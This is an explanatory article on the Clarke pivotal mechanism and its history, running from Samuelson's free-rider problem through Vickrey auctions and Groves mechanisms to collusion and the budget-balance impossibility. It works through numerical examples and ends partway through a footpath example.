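# The pivotal mechanism: taxes on decisive voters and the accountability they provide

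## Before 1971: why people misstate what a public decision is worth to them

The pivotal mechanism is a procedure for making group decisions. Each member states how many dollars each option is worth to them, the group takes the option with the highest total, and anyone whose statement changes the result pays a tax equal to the others' net loss from the change, based on the values they stated. The American economist Edward Clarke published the tax in 1971. He wanted a way to find out what a shared project is worth to the people who will share it, when each of them can gain by giving a false answer. Many economists had by then given up on this problem.

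The projects in question are public goods, which means that the supplier cannot keep anyone from using them and that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. National defence is the usual example. The textbook chapter *Public Goods* notes that television broadcasts fit the definition less well, because a broadcaster can scramble the signal. A household enjoys the light of a street lamp whoever pays for it, so it has a reason to leave the paying to its neighbours. Economists call this free-riding, and if every household does it, the street gets no lamp.

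A town council could buy the lamps for everyone, but it would need to know how many to buy. Under a rule the American economist Paul Samuelson gave in 1954, it should keep adding lamps as long as the benefit of the next one, summed over everyone who enjoys it, covers its cost. If a hundred residents would each gain $3 from another lamp, the council should buy one that costs $250, though no resident would buy it alone. To apply the rule, the council needs to know what each resident would gain. Samuelson thought no system of prices would reveal this, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). According to *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann 2016), his conclusion persuaded many economists to stop looking for a way to find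 out.

A person's *value* for an option is the most money they would give up to have it, and it is negative if they would pay to avoid it. Their *report* is the amount they tell the group. Only the person knows their value, so the group can use only the reports.

Adding up values in dollars requires assuming what economists call quasilinear preferences, meaning that a person's well-being is v(x) + m, where v(x) is their value for the chosen option x and m is the money they have left. The value does not depend on m, so the same person would pay the same for the lamp whether rich or poor. Under this assumption, the option with the highest total value is the best one in a fairly strong sense. If the group picks an option with a lower total, switching to the highest one with some set of side payments would make every member better off.

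The assumption that people's wealth doesn't affect what they would pay for a public good is false, as those who use it acknowledge. Theodore Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that if it were true, rich communities would choose the same public goods as poor ones, which the evidence strongly refutes. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, give the example of a voter who would pay $32 to have option A instead of B, and $22 to have B instead of C. These add up to $54, but she would pay only $50 to have A instead of C, because after spending the first $22 she would be poorer and less willing to part with more money. The discrepancy is small for a decision about a street lamp, but it would be large if someone could lose their house. Adding up what people would pay is also a moral choice, because it lets one rich resident who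 would pay $500 to be rid of a bus stop outweigh ten poor residents who can spare only $40 each to keep it.

### Asking people what they would pay

Suppose two neighbours consider a footbridge that costs $100 and is worth $100 to each of them. (The set-up comes from *Public Goods*, with its figures turned into dollars.) Each reports either $0 or $100. They build if the reports add up to at least $100, and they split the cost in proportion to the reports. One neighbour's net gain then depends on both reports:

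| Own report | Other neighbour reports $100 | Other neighbour reports $0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 (true) | $50 | $0 |
| $0 (false) | $100 | $0 |

Reporting $0 never leaves a neighbour worse off than reporting the truth, and sometimes leaves them $50 better off. Both neighbours can work this out, so both report $0, and nobody builds the bridge, which would have cost $100 and been worth $200 to the two of them together.

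Cutting the link between what people report and what they pay removes the reason to understate, but it gives people who want the project a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the $100 bridge is worth nothing to one neighbour and $75 to the other, and each pays a flat $50 if it is built. The bridge is not worth building, but the neighbour who wants it can get it built by reporting $100. He gains $25 and his neighbour loses $50. If a distant government paid the whole bill, there would be no limit to the exaggeration, because someone who valued the bridge at $1 would lose nothing by reporting $1 million.

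People understate what a public good is worth to them when they must pay the amount they report, and overstate it when their report doesn't affect what they pay. A scheme that goes back to the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl also gives people a reason to understate. The government announces what share of the cost each person will bear, each person says how much of the good they want at that share, and the government adjusts the shares until everyone asks for the same amount. If everyone answers honestly, the result is efficient, because the people who care most end up paying most. But a person who can predict how the others will respond can get a smaller share by pretending to want less than he does.

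### Counting votes

Majority voting removes the reason to lie, at least when there are only two options. A vote for the option you like less can only help it win, so people vote honestly, as Zeckhauser (1973) observes in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*. With three or more candidates, they may desert a favourite who has no chance. But even an honest vote reveals little about what the decision is worth to the voter.

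Suppose three voters choose between A and B by majority vote. Two prefer A, which is worth $10 more to each of them, and the third prefers B by $50. A wins. The two winners gain $20 in total and the third voter loses $50, so the group is $30 worse off than it would have been with B. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the general point in the chapter *Simple Majority Voting* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962): a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter have equal votes, and both could gain if they were free to trade. Here the third voter could offer the other two $15 each to switch, which would leave each of them $5 better off than under A and him $20 better off. But once payments are allowed, each of the two has a reason to hold out for more by claiming that A is worth $24 to him, which brings back the misreporting that the vote had removed.

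In other words, the two winners impose a loss on the third voter and pay nothing for it. Economists call a gain or loss that one person's action causes for others an *externality*. Every vote that changes a decision creates one, and under majority rule the voter does not pay for it.

Majority voting does not always harm the group. If A is worth 10 more than B to each of two voters and 50 less to a third, the majority follows the median, or middle, difference of +10, while the group's interest depends on the average, which is −10. When the median and the average have the same sign, the majority chooses the better option for the group. With differences of +20, +5 and −10, for example, both are +5, so A wins and is the better choice.

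Howard Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, gave the condition under which this works for voting on how much of a public good to buy. As Bergstrom (1981) restates it in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*, majority voting is efficient if all voters pay equal tax shares and their valuations of a little more of the good are spread symmetrically, so that the average equals the median. Incomes are not spread symmetrically, because a few are very large, and Bergstrom notes that majority voting can then be inefficient even among voters with identical tastes and equal taxes. The majority buys too little if richer people want more of the good, because the average valuation is then above the median, and too much if poorer people want more of it.

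### Vickrey's auction

Work on markets and auctions produced a way to get honest figures. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey considered a state agency trying to set the right price in a market with few traders. The agency needs to know what the goods cost each seller and what they are worth to each buyer, but both sides have a reason to misstate these figures. Vickrey found a set of payments under which every trader does best by answering truthfully. The agency would pay out more than it took in, though, and he thought there was only a slight chance that anyone would adopt the scheme. He then turned to the more limited problem of selling a single object by sealed bid.

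Suppose the object is worth $100 to Ana, $80 to Ben and $50 to Cy. In an ordinary sealed-bid sale, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. If Ana bids $100, she gains nothing by winning, so she bids less, and how much less depends on what she expects the others to bid. Vickrey worked out the simple case where each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the same maximum. With three bidders, each should bid two thirds of their value, so Ana bids about $67. If Ben misjudges and bids $70, he gets the object although it is worth more to Ana.

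Vickrey changed the rule so that the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids their value, Ana bids $100, wins, pays $80, and gains $20. She can't do better with another bid. If she bid $90 or $150, she would still win and pay $80, and if she bid $70, she would lose the object to Ben and gain nothing. Ben can't do better either, because to win he would have to bid over $100, and he would then pay $100 for something worth $80 to him.

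The same argument works for any figures. Let V be a bidder's value and B the highest bid among her rivals. She gains V − B if she wins and zero if she loses. Her own bid doesn't change either amount; it only determines whether she buys at price B. She wants to buy exactly when B is below V, and bidding V achieves this for every possible B, so she doesn't need to guess what the others will do. A procedure with this property is *strategy-proof*, meaning that for each participant a truthful report is at least as good as any other, whatever the others report.

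Charging the winner the third-highest bid instead of the second-highest would bring back the problem that the second-price rule solved. Ben could bid $110, win, and pay Cy's $50 for an object worth $80 to him. Vickrey showed that bidders would then bid above their values, by an amount that depends on their guesses about each other.

The second price works because it equals the value that Ana's presence takes away from everyone else. If she had stayed at home, Ben would have had the object, which is worth $80 to him, so she pays $80. Tideman and Plassmann add that the group loses exactly as much as a bidder loses by misreporting. If Ana bids $70, she forfeits her $20 gain, and the object goes to Ben, who values it $20 less than she does.

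Vickrey acknowledged the format's weaknesses. Ana and Ben can collude, with Ben bidding nothing so that Ana pays only $50. A dishonest seller can also add a fake bid of $99, so Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party collect and certify all the bids. The format was in use long before he analysed it, and *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces it to nineteenth-century stamp dealers. Vickrey did not apply the idea to public goods.

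### What a voter might answer for

Ana pays for what she takes from Ben, and Ben's bid sets the amount. Holding voters accountable in a similar way requires deciding what they should be accountable for, and there is more than one possible answer.

Suppose that B in the three-voter example is a flood wall, and that the group now adds up reports, so the third voter's $50 changes the decision from A to B. Before the vote, he also said that the wall had a 95 percent chance of holding. The group could hold him accountable in three ways. It could charge him for the loss that the others report from his influence, which is $20, the amount by which they said they preferred A. He would owe this on the day of the vote, whether the wall later stands or falls. It could instead judge his forecast with a scoring rule, a formula that pays people according to the probability they stated and what then happened.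 He would do well if the wall held and badly if it failed, and his score would be the same if his vote had changed nothing. Or it could make him answer for the result. If the wall failed and flooded the other two voters at a cost of $300 each, he would owe them up to $600, and if it held he would owe nothing.

In a 1968 paper on road accidents, which Tideman and Plassmann quote, Vickrey argued that economic efficiency would be best served if anyone whose action led to damage paid "the full amount of the damage so inflicted", whether or not they were at fault. His one reservation was that accident losses can be catastrophic relative to what the people involved own.

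Under Clarke's tax, as Tideman and Tullock describe it, a voter may leave the outcome alone or change it "at a price of the reported net loss to other voters". Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, aimed to end free-riding by getting people to reveal their true demands. His charges depend on the cost of supplying the good, the cost shares that society assigns in advance, and the demands that participants reveal, but not on how the good turns out. He conceded that under his system, as under any other, people would have little reason to put effort into working out what a public good would do for them, because "information about the benefits of a public good is itself a public good".

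## 1971 to 1976: the tax on the decisive voter

Edward Clarke had worked out his tax by the spring of 1968, when he was a graduate student at the University of Chicago. He stopped a fellow student, Nicolaus Tideman, in the hall and offered to explain how to get people to report truthfully what a public good was worth to them. Tideman had accepted Samuelson's remark about false signals, so he concluded that Clarke was deluding himself and put him off. Tideman (2013) recalls this in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process*, a chapter in *Public Choice, Past and Present*, edited by Lee (2013).

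Tideman took another seven years to understand the idea. He and Clarke spoke at the same Chicago seminar in 1971 and had adjacent chapters in a 1972 book on public pricing, but he didn't understand Clarke's argument either time. Gordon Tullock, the editor of *Public Choice*, hadn't understood it either, but he published Clarke's paper in 1971 because he thought that if it was right it was important. At a conference in March 1975, Martin Bailey, an economist Tideman greatly respected, told him that Clarke was right. Tideman went back to the paper and understood it in about ten minutes. He explained it to Tullock and some colleagues the same day, and after five minutes Tullock was finishing his sentences. Tullock said that nobody would ever understand the idea from Clarke's explanation, and that he and Tideman should write a better one.

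Tideman and Tullock published their article in the *Journal of Political Economy* in December 1976. They called the mechanism the "demand-revealing process" and credited Clarke, Groves and Vickrey. They thought Clarke's work had been neglected partly because his writing was difficult and partly because almost any economist in the field would find the idea counterintuitive.

Clarke still had no doctorate. According to the Cato Institute, the economist George Stigler refused to accept Clarke's dissertation until colleagues warned him that it might win Clarke a Nobel Prize, and Clarke received the degree in 1978. Tideman remembers Tullock giving Stigler this warning over the phone. But Tideman also says that George Tolley, who supervised the dissertation, told him that there had never been a stalemate and that Clarke had just taken a long time to produce a satisfactory draft.

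Theodore Groves reached the same idea through the theory of organisations. His 1968 Berkeley dissertation, published as *Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973), was on how to pay the managers of a large firm so that they tell its head the truth. Tideman recalls that Martin Loeb, a student of Groves, asked in class whether the idea would also solve the problem of public goods. In 1975 Groves and Loeb published a procedure equivalent to Clarke's.

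Bonanno (2015) writes in a game theory textbook that Vickrey's auction influenced Clarke. Tideman and Tullock say that neither Clarke nor Groves knew of Vickrey's work or of each other's. This seems more likely, since neither Clarke's paper nor Groves's cites Vickrey.

### Two options

Tideman and Tullock begin with three voters and two options. Voter 1 would pay $30 and voter 3 would pay $40 to have A instead of B, while voter 2 would pay $60 to have B instead of A. If all three report truthfully, A wins $70 to $60.

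To find a voter's tax, the group leaves out that voter's report and looks at what the other two would have chosen. Without voter 1's report, B would have won $60 to $40, so his report changed the decision from B to A. According to their own reports, the other two are together $20 worse off with A than with B, so he pays $20.

| Voter | Value | Choice without this voter | Price of changing it | Tax paid | Gain from voting |
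| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $30 for A | B, by $60 to $40 | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| 2 | $60 for B | A, by $70 to $0 | $70 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $40 for A | B, by $60 to $30 | $30 | $30 | $10 |

Voter 1 cannot do better with a false report. If he reports anything above $20, whether $21 or $1,000, A wins and he pays $20, because the tax depends only on the other two reports. If he reports less than $20, B wins, and he misses an outcome worth $30 to him that he could have had for $20. At exactly $20 the totals tie and the group tosses a coin. The same reasoning applies to voter 3, who gets A for $30 with any report above $30 and loses it with any report below $30.

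Voter 2 pays nothing, because A would have won without him. He gains nothing by understating, since B loses anyway. To make B win he would have to report more than $70, say $100, and he would then pay $70 for a change worth $60 to him.

None of these voters can gain by lying, but some lies would not hurt the liar either. Voter 2 could report $69 instead of $60. A would still win and he would still pay nothing, but voter 1's tax would rise to $29 and voter 3's to $39. The theory assumes he cares only about the decision and his own money, so he has no reason to do this. He would have one if he wanted to punish the winners. Bonanno makes the same point about Vickrey's auction, where bidding one's true value is not always best for someone who wants the winner to pay as much as possible.

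The tax can fall on someone whose vote makes a project go ahead, as well as on someone whose vote stops one. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) gives an example in which three people decide whether to build a project that costs $30, split equally. They value it at $6, $7 and $25, a total of $38, so they build it. The first two would not have built it on their own, because at $10 each they lose $4 and $3. The third therefore pays a tax of $7, equal to their combined loss, and is still $8 better off than without the project.

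If the values are instead $4, $3 and $22, they add up to $29, and the group doesn't build. Without the first person, the other two would have gone ahead, because one would lose $7 and the other would gain $12. The first person therefore pays $5 for blocking the project. The second pays $6 by the same reasoning, so the group collects $11 in tax even though it doesn't build the project.

As Bonanno notes, a person can easily avoid being pivotal by reporting exactly her own share of the cost, because she then never changes the decision and never pays the tax. But she also gives up her influence, which can leave her worse off. If the first person in Apt's second case reports $10 instead of $4, the group builds the project and she is $6 worse off, when she could have stopped it by paying $5. In Bonanno's example, a resident who avoids the tax this way ends up with $40, but she would have $45 if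 she told the truth and paid a tax of $15.

### Three options

With three options, majority voting may not produce a winner. Tideman and Tullock add an option C to their example without changing each voter's difference in value between A and B.

| Voter | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50 | $20 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $60 | $20 |
| 3 | $40 | $0 | $50 |
| Total | $90 | $80 | $70 |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so pairwise majority votes could cycle without settling on a winner. Adding up the reports gives each option one total, so there can be a tie but not a cycle. A wins with a total of $90.

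The tax works as before. Without voter 1, the totals would be $40 for A, $60 for B and $70 for C, so the others would have chosen C. His report changed the choice to A, which is worth $30 less to them, so he pays $30. Without voter 3, the others would have chosen B, worth $80 to them. A is worth only $50 to them, so she also pays $30. Without voter 2, A would have won anyway, so he pays nothing.

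The reports of the others, in effect, set a price on each option for each voter. The price is zero for whatever the others would choose on their own. For any other option, it is the amount by which they prefer their own choice. This is each voter's value for each option, less the price to that voter:

| Voter | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50 − $30 = **$20** | $20 − $10 = $10 | $0 − $0 = $0 |
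| 2 | $0 − $0 = **$0** | $60 − $70 = −$10 | $20 − $40 = −$20 |
| 3 | $40 − $30 = **$10** | $0 − $0 = $0 | $50 − $60 = −$10 |

All three voters do best with A at these prices, though it is the favourite of only one. Voter 3 likes C better, but C would cost her $60 and A costs her $30. Voter 2 likes both B and C better, but neither is worth its price to him.

Suppose voter 1 tries to cut his tax by reporting only $25 for A and leaving his other figures unchanged. Tideman and Tullock mistakenly say that C would then win. The totals for A, B and C would be $65, $80 and $70, so B would win, and voter 1 would pay $10 for an option worth $20 to him. Their conclusion still holds, because his net gain would be $10, compared with $20 if he told the truth.

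An option that loses can still affect the taxes. Adding C raises Voter 1's tax from $20 to $30, because without him the other two would now choose C instead of B.

The procedure requires each voter to put all the options on a single scale. The voter whose $32 for A over B and $22 for B over C came to only $50 for A over C can't do this exactly. Tideman and Tullock show that letting her report each pair separately could bring back the cycle. They add a second voter, who would pay $31 for B over A, $21 for C over B and $51 for C over A. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by $1. It isn't clear how to calculate the tax in this case, and the voters again have a reason to misreport. Tideman and Tullock therefore ask each voter to round her preferences off to a single scale herself.

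### Why the truth is the best report

The general rule covers any number of voters and options. Take one voter, and write

- v(d) for what option d is really worth to her,
- r(d) for what she reports that it is worth,
- R(d) for the total that everyone else reports for it.

The group chooses the option d* for which r(d) + R(d) is highest. Let M be the highest value that R(d) takes for any option. M is the most that the others could have had without her, going by their own reports. With her they get R(d*), so her tax is M − R(d*). Her net payoff is the value of the chosen option to her, less the tax:

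v(d*) − [M − R(d*)] = [v(d*) + R(d*)] − M

She can't change M, which depends only on the others' reports. Her report affects only which option the group chooses, so she wants the option with the highest v(d) + R(d). The group chooses the option with the highest r(d) + R(d). If she reports r = v, these are the same option, and no other report can get her a better one. The mechanism is therefore strategy-proof.

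The proof doesn't assume that the others are honest, so the voter does best by telling the truth even if the reports in R(d) are false. If the others are honest, v(d) + R(d) is the option's total value to the group, so each self-interested voter wants what is best for the group as a whole.

The formula also implies that the tax is never negative, because R(d*) can't exceed M, and that a truthful voter never ends up worse off than if she had stayed at home. She pays nothing if the group chooses the others' favourite, and the group chooses something else only if she gains at least as much as she pays.

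Groves's rule is more general. Only the part of the payment that depends on the voter's own report affects her incentives, and that part is R(d*), what the others report for the chosen option. Apt defines a *Groves mechanism* as one in which the group makes the efficient choice and each participant receives R(d*) plus any amount that doesn't depend on her own report. The proof above works for every Groves mechanism, with that amount replacing −M. The wider family is called VCG, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

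The simplest mechanism in this family sets the extra amount at zero, so each voter receives the sum of what the others report. In the example with two options, voter 1 would receive $40, voter 2 $70 and voter 3 $30. All three would report truthfully, but paying them would take $140, for a decision worth $70 to its supporters. The pivotal mechanism subtracts M from each payment, so nobody receives money and only those who change the decision pay. Vickrey's auction for a single object follows from the same formula. For Ana, M is Ben's $80 and R(d*) is zero, so she pays $80.

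Groves applied the rule to a firm whose division managers each know things that the head of the firm doesn't. Suppose a spare truck would add $50,000 to the northern division's profit and $80,000 to the southern division's, and only the managers know these figures. If each manager's pay rises with his own division's profit, the northern manager has an incentive to say the truck is worth $100,000 to him. Groves instead has the head credit each manager with his own division's profit, plus the profit she expects from the other divisions based on their managers' reports, minus a fixed charge. The northern manager's account then goes up by $50,000 if he gets the truck and by $80,000 if the south gets it, so he wants the south to have it.

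Groves compared this with two more familiar ways of paying people. A firm can pay a wage to those who make the right decision and dismiss those who don't, but then the head has to know what the right decision was, which is the information she lacked. It can also give every manager a share of the total profit. If all the profit goes to the head first, profit sharing also leads managers to tell the truth, and it requires less of her. But each manager's pay then falls whenever another manager runs his division badly. Under Groves's scheme, a manager's pay depends on what the other managers tell the head, but not on how good their later decisions are.

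The credit for the other divisions depends on what the head expects at the time, not on what they later earn. If the southern truck breaks down in its first week, the northern manager keeps his $80,000. Groves also had to assume that the managers' circumstances are independent, so that what one manager knows about his own division gives him no information about another's.

Richard Zeckhauser had a similar idea in a dissertation that he, too, finished in 1968. As Tideman describes it, everyone involved in a car accident would pay its full cost to the government, which would compensate them for their losses and divide the rest equally among the whole community. If two cars collide and cause $10,000 in damage, each driver pays $10,000, and the government has $10,000 left after compensating both. Neither driver can count on the other to bear part of the cost, so each has a reason to take as much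 care as if all the damage were his own. Each payment equals the actual damage, which nobody has to report in advance.

### What the losers get, and where the money goes

According to *Incentive-based Decentralization*, the guiding principle of all these procedures is to "charge each individual the cost to all others of his choice", or to pay him the benefit to them. The cost depends on the baseline, which under the pivotal mechanism is the decision the others would have made without him.

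Tideman and Tullock describe this as a property right, which they call "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". Each voter may have whatever the others would choose without his vote, free of charge, but must pay to get anything else. They see a resemblance to majority rule, under which a voter is entitled to whatever a majority of the others want and can decide the outcome only if the others are tied.

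This isn't much of an entitlement for voter 2. The others want A, so A is chosen, leaving him $60 worse off than B would have. He gets no compensation, not even from the $50 in tax that voters 1 and 3 pay between them.

If the group paid losers for their losses, any voter who expected to lose would have a reason to exaggerate his loss. Voter 2 could report a loss of $69 and collect $69 without risk, because A would still win as long as his report stayed below $70. The group would then no longer know what its options were worth.

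The tax also need not equal the loser's loss. Voter 1 pays $20, which is voter 2's loss of $60 less voter 3's gain of $40. Suppose a fourth voter joins who would also pay $40 to have A. A now wins by $110 to $60, and it would still win if any one of its three supporters were removed, so none of them is pivotal and none of them pays. Voter 2 still loses $60, but the tax charges voters only for the difference they each make on their own.

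The publisher of Clarke's later book, *Demand Revelation and the Provision of Public Goods* (2000), writes that under the tax people "will adequately consider the social cost of their influence on social outcomes". This is right if "influence" means only changing the decision. Voters who are sure that the decision will go their way by a wide margin have no such cost to consider.

This makes the mechanism dangerous for anyone whose interests are very different from everyone else's. Tideman and Tullock consider a proposal to tear down one person's house and replace it with a park. If the neighbours report that the park is worth more to them than the house is to its occupant, the house comes down. They reply that majority rule can just as easily be used to confiscate people's property, and that under either system they would expect people to want constitutional limits on what the group may vote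 on. For example, a proposal to take someone's property might be allowed only if it included reasonable compensation. The compensation would be set in the proposal and wouldn't depend on what the owner reported in the vote, so he would have nothing to gain by inflating his report.

The group also can't simply return the tax money to the voters, because they would then shape their reports to raise one another's taxes. Suppose that the three of them share the $50 of tax equally, so that each gets $16.67. If voter 2 reports $69 instead of $60, the other two pay $68 between them, and his share rises to $22.67. He gains $6 by lying, at no risk. The proof above would fail, because M − R(d*) would no longer be the only payment that a report could affect.

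Tideman and Tullock conclude that the group must waste the tax revenue or give it to people who didn't vote. They also suggest that two communities could agree to swap their revenues, so that each benefits from a tax that its own members can't influence. If there are more than a hundred or so voters, they think dividing the money equally would do little harm, because one vote rarely changes the result and there is usually nothing to divide. Clarke had suggested that the government could instead estimate in advance how much it would collect and pay this out as a lump sum before anybody reported anything.

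In a small group the waste can be serious. A is worth only $10 more than B to the three voters together, and they pay $50 in tax to get it. If they burn the money, they end up worse off than they would have been with B and no tax. Tideman and Tullock accept that the taxes in their examples are substantial, and attribute this to the small number of voters.

### Choosing how much

Clarke's 1971 paper was about how much of a public good to supply, rather than which of two options to choose. That makes the arithmetic harder and probably explains some of the trouble his readers had.

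Before anyone reports, the town assigns each person a share of the cost of every unit, a job Clarke thought a court might do. The shares can be arbitrary as long as they add up to the full cost and don't depend on what people report. Each person then reports a schedule of what one more unit would be worth to her at each quantity. The town supplies the quantity at which the reported values add up to the cost of one more unit, which is Samuelson's rule. If someone reports nothing, the town assumes she is willing to pay exactly her assigned share at any quantity, which leaves the decision to the others.

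Suppose that a town is deciding how many hours to light its streets each night, and that each hour costs $100 a month. An innkeeper's assigned share is $20 for each hour, and the other residents together pay the remaining $80. The more hours there are, the less an extra one is worth:

| Hours of light | Worth of one more hour to the innkeeper | To the others together | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
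| 4 | $50 | $80 | $130 |
| 5 | $45 | $70 | $115 |
| 6 | $40 | $60 | $100 |
| 8 | $30 | $40 | $70 |

If the innkeeper reported nothing, the others would choose four hours, where an extra hour is worth the $80 they would pay for it. With her report included, the town chooses six hours, where an extra hour is worth $100 to everyone combined, which equals its cost. The two extra hours cost the others $160 and are worth $140 to them (an average of $70 an hour), so they lose $20. The innkeeper pays this $20 as her pivotal tax. She also pays $20 for each of the six hours as her share of the cost, which brings her bill to $140.

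On a graph, the $20 is the area of a triangle. The price she must pay for a little more light is the $100 cost less what the others would pay for it. This price rises from $20 at four hours to $40 at six, while her assigned share stays at $20. The triangle between the two lines has a base of two hours and a height of $20, so its area is $20. Clarke divides the same bill into a fixed charge of $80 for the four hours the others would have chosen and a variable charge of $60 for the two hours she added.

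Those two hours are worth $90 to her and cost her $60, so she gains $30 by voting. If she exaggerated and pushed the town to eight hours, the last two would cost her $100 but be worth only $70 to her. If she understated and held it to five, she would save $35 but lose an hour worth $42.50 to her. Either way, she would be worse off than if she had told the truth.

Under Lindahl's scheme, by contrast, she would pay the same price for every hour, equal to what she says the last one is worth to her. At six hours she would pay $40 for each, or $240. By understating that value, she could bring the town down to five hours and her price down to $30, which would cut her bill to $150. She would save $90 by giving up an hour worth $42.50. In Clarke's terms, the leftover cost is an average price under Lindahl's scheme, so one low report makes every hour cheaper. Clarke's own scheme makes it a marginal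 price, with a separate price for each extra hour, so she can't lower the price of the earlier hours by pretending not to want the later ones.

The triangle tax also applies to someone who wants less light. Suppose an astronomer with the same assigned share replaces the innkeeper and values each hour of light at only $10. The others would choose four hours without him, but the town chooses three with him. The fourth hour was worth $85 to the others and would have cost them $80, so they lose $5 without it. The astronomer pays that $5 as a tax. He also gives up light worth $10 to him, but his share of the cost falls by $20, so he ends up $5 better off.

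The triangles result from assigning people the wrong shares. If the innkeeper's share had been $40 and the others' share $60, the others would have chosen six hours without her, so her report would have changed nothing and she would have owed no tax. Shares that fit everybody's preferences this well are Lindahl's shares, and they eliminate the surplus.

Tideman and Tullock suggest asking for bids to choose an official who sets the shares, and deducting from his pay some multiple of the total area of the triangles. He would then want to guess the shares as accurately as he could, perhaps with statistical estimates of what different kinds of people want. He mustn't use how a person has voted before, because the innkeeper would then understate her wish for street lighting this year to get a smaller share of the cost next year.

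## 1976 to 1979: what the tax cannot do

Tideman and Tullock opened their 1976 article by warning that the new process "will not cure cancer, stop the tides" or solve many other problems. They conceded early on that groups of voters can exploit it, and that a single voter has little reason to study the question before reporting. Over the next three years other economists, including Groves, found further faults. Some of these arise because the proof that reporting truthfully is a voter's best choice takes the other reports as given, so it covers only a voter who acts alone.

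### Voters who act together

In the vote between A and B, voters 1 and 3 would pay $30 and $40 to have A, and voter 2 would pay $60 to have B. If all three are honest, A wins and its two supporters owe taxes of $20 and $30. Suppose instead that those two agree beforehand to report $100 each. A now wins by $200 to $60, and would still win by $100 to $60 if one of their reports were removed. Neither voter is pivotal, so neither pays the tax, and together they save $50.

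This does not harm voter 2, who would have lost anyway. But the same two reports would also win the vote if A were worth only $5 to each of the other two voters. The group would then choose an option worth $10 in total over one worth $60, a loss of $50. In an honest vote, voter 2 would have gotten B and paid $10, but with these reports the other two get A and pay nothing.

The agreement requires some trust, because each voter relies on the other's exaggeration. If voter 1 reported his true $5, A would still win, by $105 to $60, but voter 3 would owe $55. Voter 1 would gain nothing by reporting honestly, though, since A wins and he pays nothing either way. Price-fixing agreements are harder to sustain, because each firm can profit by secretly undercutting the rest.

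Voter 2 can't defend himself alone, because to win he would have to report more than $200, and he would then owe $200 for an option worth $60 to him. But if he and a friend each reported $250 for B, it would win by $500 to $200 and neither would be pivotal, so neither would owe the tax. The decision then goes to whichever side exaggerates more.

Tideman and Tullock calculated how much a group can gain by coordinating its votes when a town is choosing a quantity, such as minutes of street lighting. Suppose that each of ten residents would add one minute by voting honestly, for a total of ten. If they cooperate, each reports the net benefit of an extra minute to all ten of them and so adds ten minutes, for a total of 100. Each member's gain from cooperating rises with the square of the number of other members, and with the square of the gap between what a minute is worth to her and her share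 of its cost. Lindahl's shares make that gap zero, so such groups have little to gain in a town that sets its cost shares close to Lindahl's.

They suspected that the process was nonetheless less open to group manipulation than most voting methods, because organising a group is hard when the town is deciding many things at once. They did not prove this, and experimenters later studied such manipulation in the laboratory.

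Changing the payments doesn't prevent collusion. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that two voters acting together can manipulate any Groves mechanism, although they also argued that these mechanisms are somewhat robust in one sense.

The reason is easiest to see for a yes-or-no project. If the project goes ahead, a voter in a Groves mechanism receives the sum of the others' reports, plus an extra amount that may depend on those reports. If it doesn't, he receives only the extra amount. Suppose his friend raises her report by $1 and the decision doesn't change. Her own payment stays the same, because her report affects it only through the decision. For his payment to stay the same too, the extra amount would have to fall by $1 if the project goes ahead and stay the same if it doesn't. But the extra amount can't depend on whether the project goes ahead,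 because his own report helps to decide that. So in at least one of the two cases, his friend can increase his payment by raising or lowering her report, at no cost to herself.

### Money that leaves the group

In Apt's second example, three people who value a $30 project at $4, $3 and $22 reject it, and the first two pay a total of $11 in tax. Building it would have left the three only $1 worse off in total. A majority vote would also have rejected the project, by two to one, with no tax.

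Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that no payments can keep the reports truthful and the decision efficient while also summing to zero among the participants, a requirement called *budget balance*. Their argument has two steps. The first, in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977), shows that Groves mechanisms are the only ones in which truth is always the best report and the decision is always efficient.

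To see why, suppose a group is deciding on a yes-or-no project and every report but one voter's is fixed. His payment can change with his report only if the decision changes too. Otherwise he would choose whichever report brought him more money for the same decision. So he receives P if the group goes ahead and Q if it doesn't. If the project is worth v to him, he wants it when v + P is greater than Q, or v is above Q − P. Let W be the sum of the others' reports, after subtracting their shares of the cost. The group should go ahead when v + W is above zero, or v is above −W.

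Truthful reports give the efficient decision only if these two thresholds are the same, so P − Q must equal W. He must receive W more if the project goes ahead than if it doesn't, which is Groves's rule. The designer can still choose Q, which may depend on the others' reports but not on his.

This argument works only if v can take any value near the threshold. If the project could be worth only $0 or $100 to him, any threshold in between would separate the two cases, and other payments would also work. Holmstrom (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, proved that Groves mechanisms remain the only solution when the possible preferences form a smoothly connected set, and gave an example with other solutions when the set is not smoothly connected.

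The second step is to show that a Groves mechanism can't always balance. Suppose two neighbours are considering a footpath that costs nothing, and each would either gain $10 from it or lose $5. If they open it, each receives the amount that the other reports.

| First neighbour | Second neighbour | Open the path? | Total paid out, before extra amounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gains $10 | gains $10 | yes | $20 |
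| gains $10 | loses $5 | yes | $5 |
| loses $5 | gains $10 | yes | $5 |
| loses $5 | loses $5 | no | $0 |

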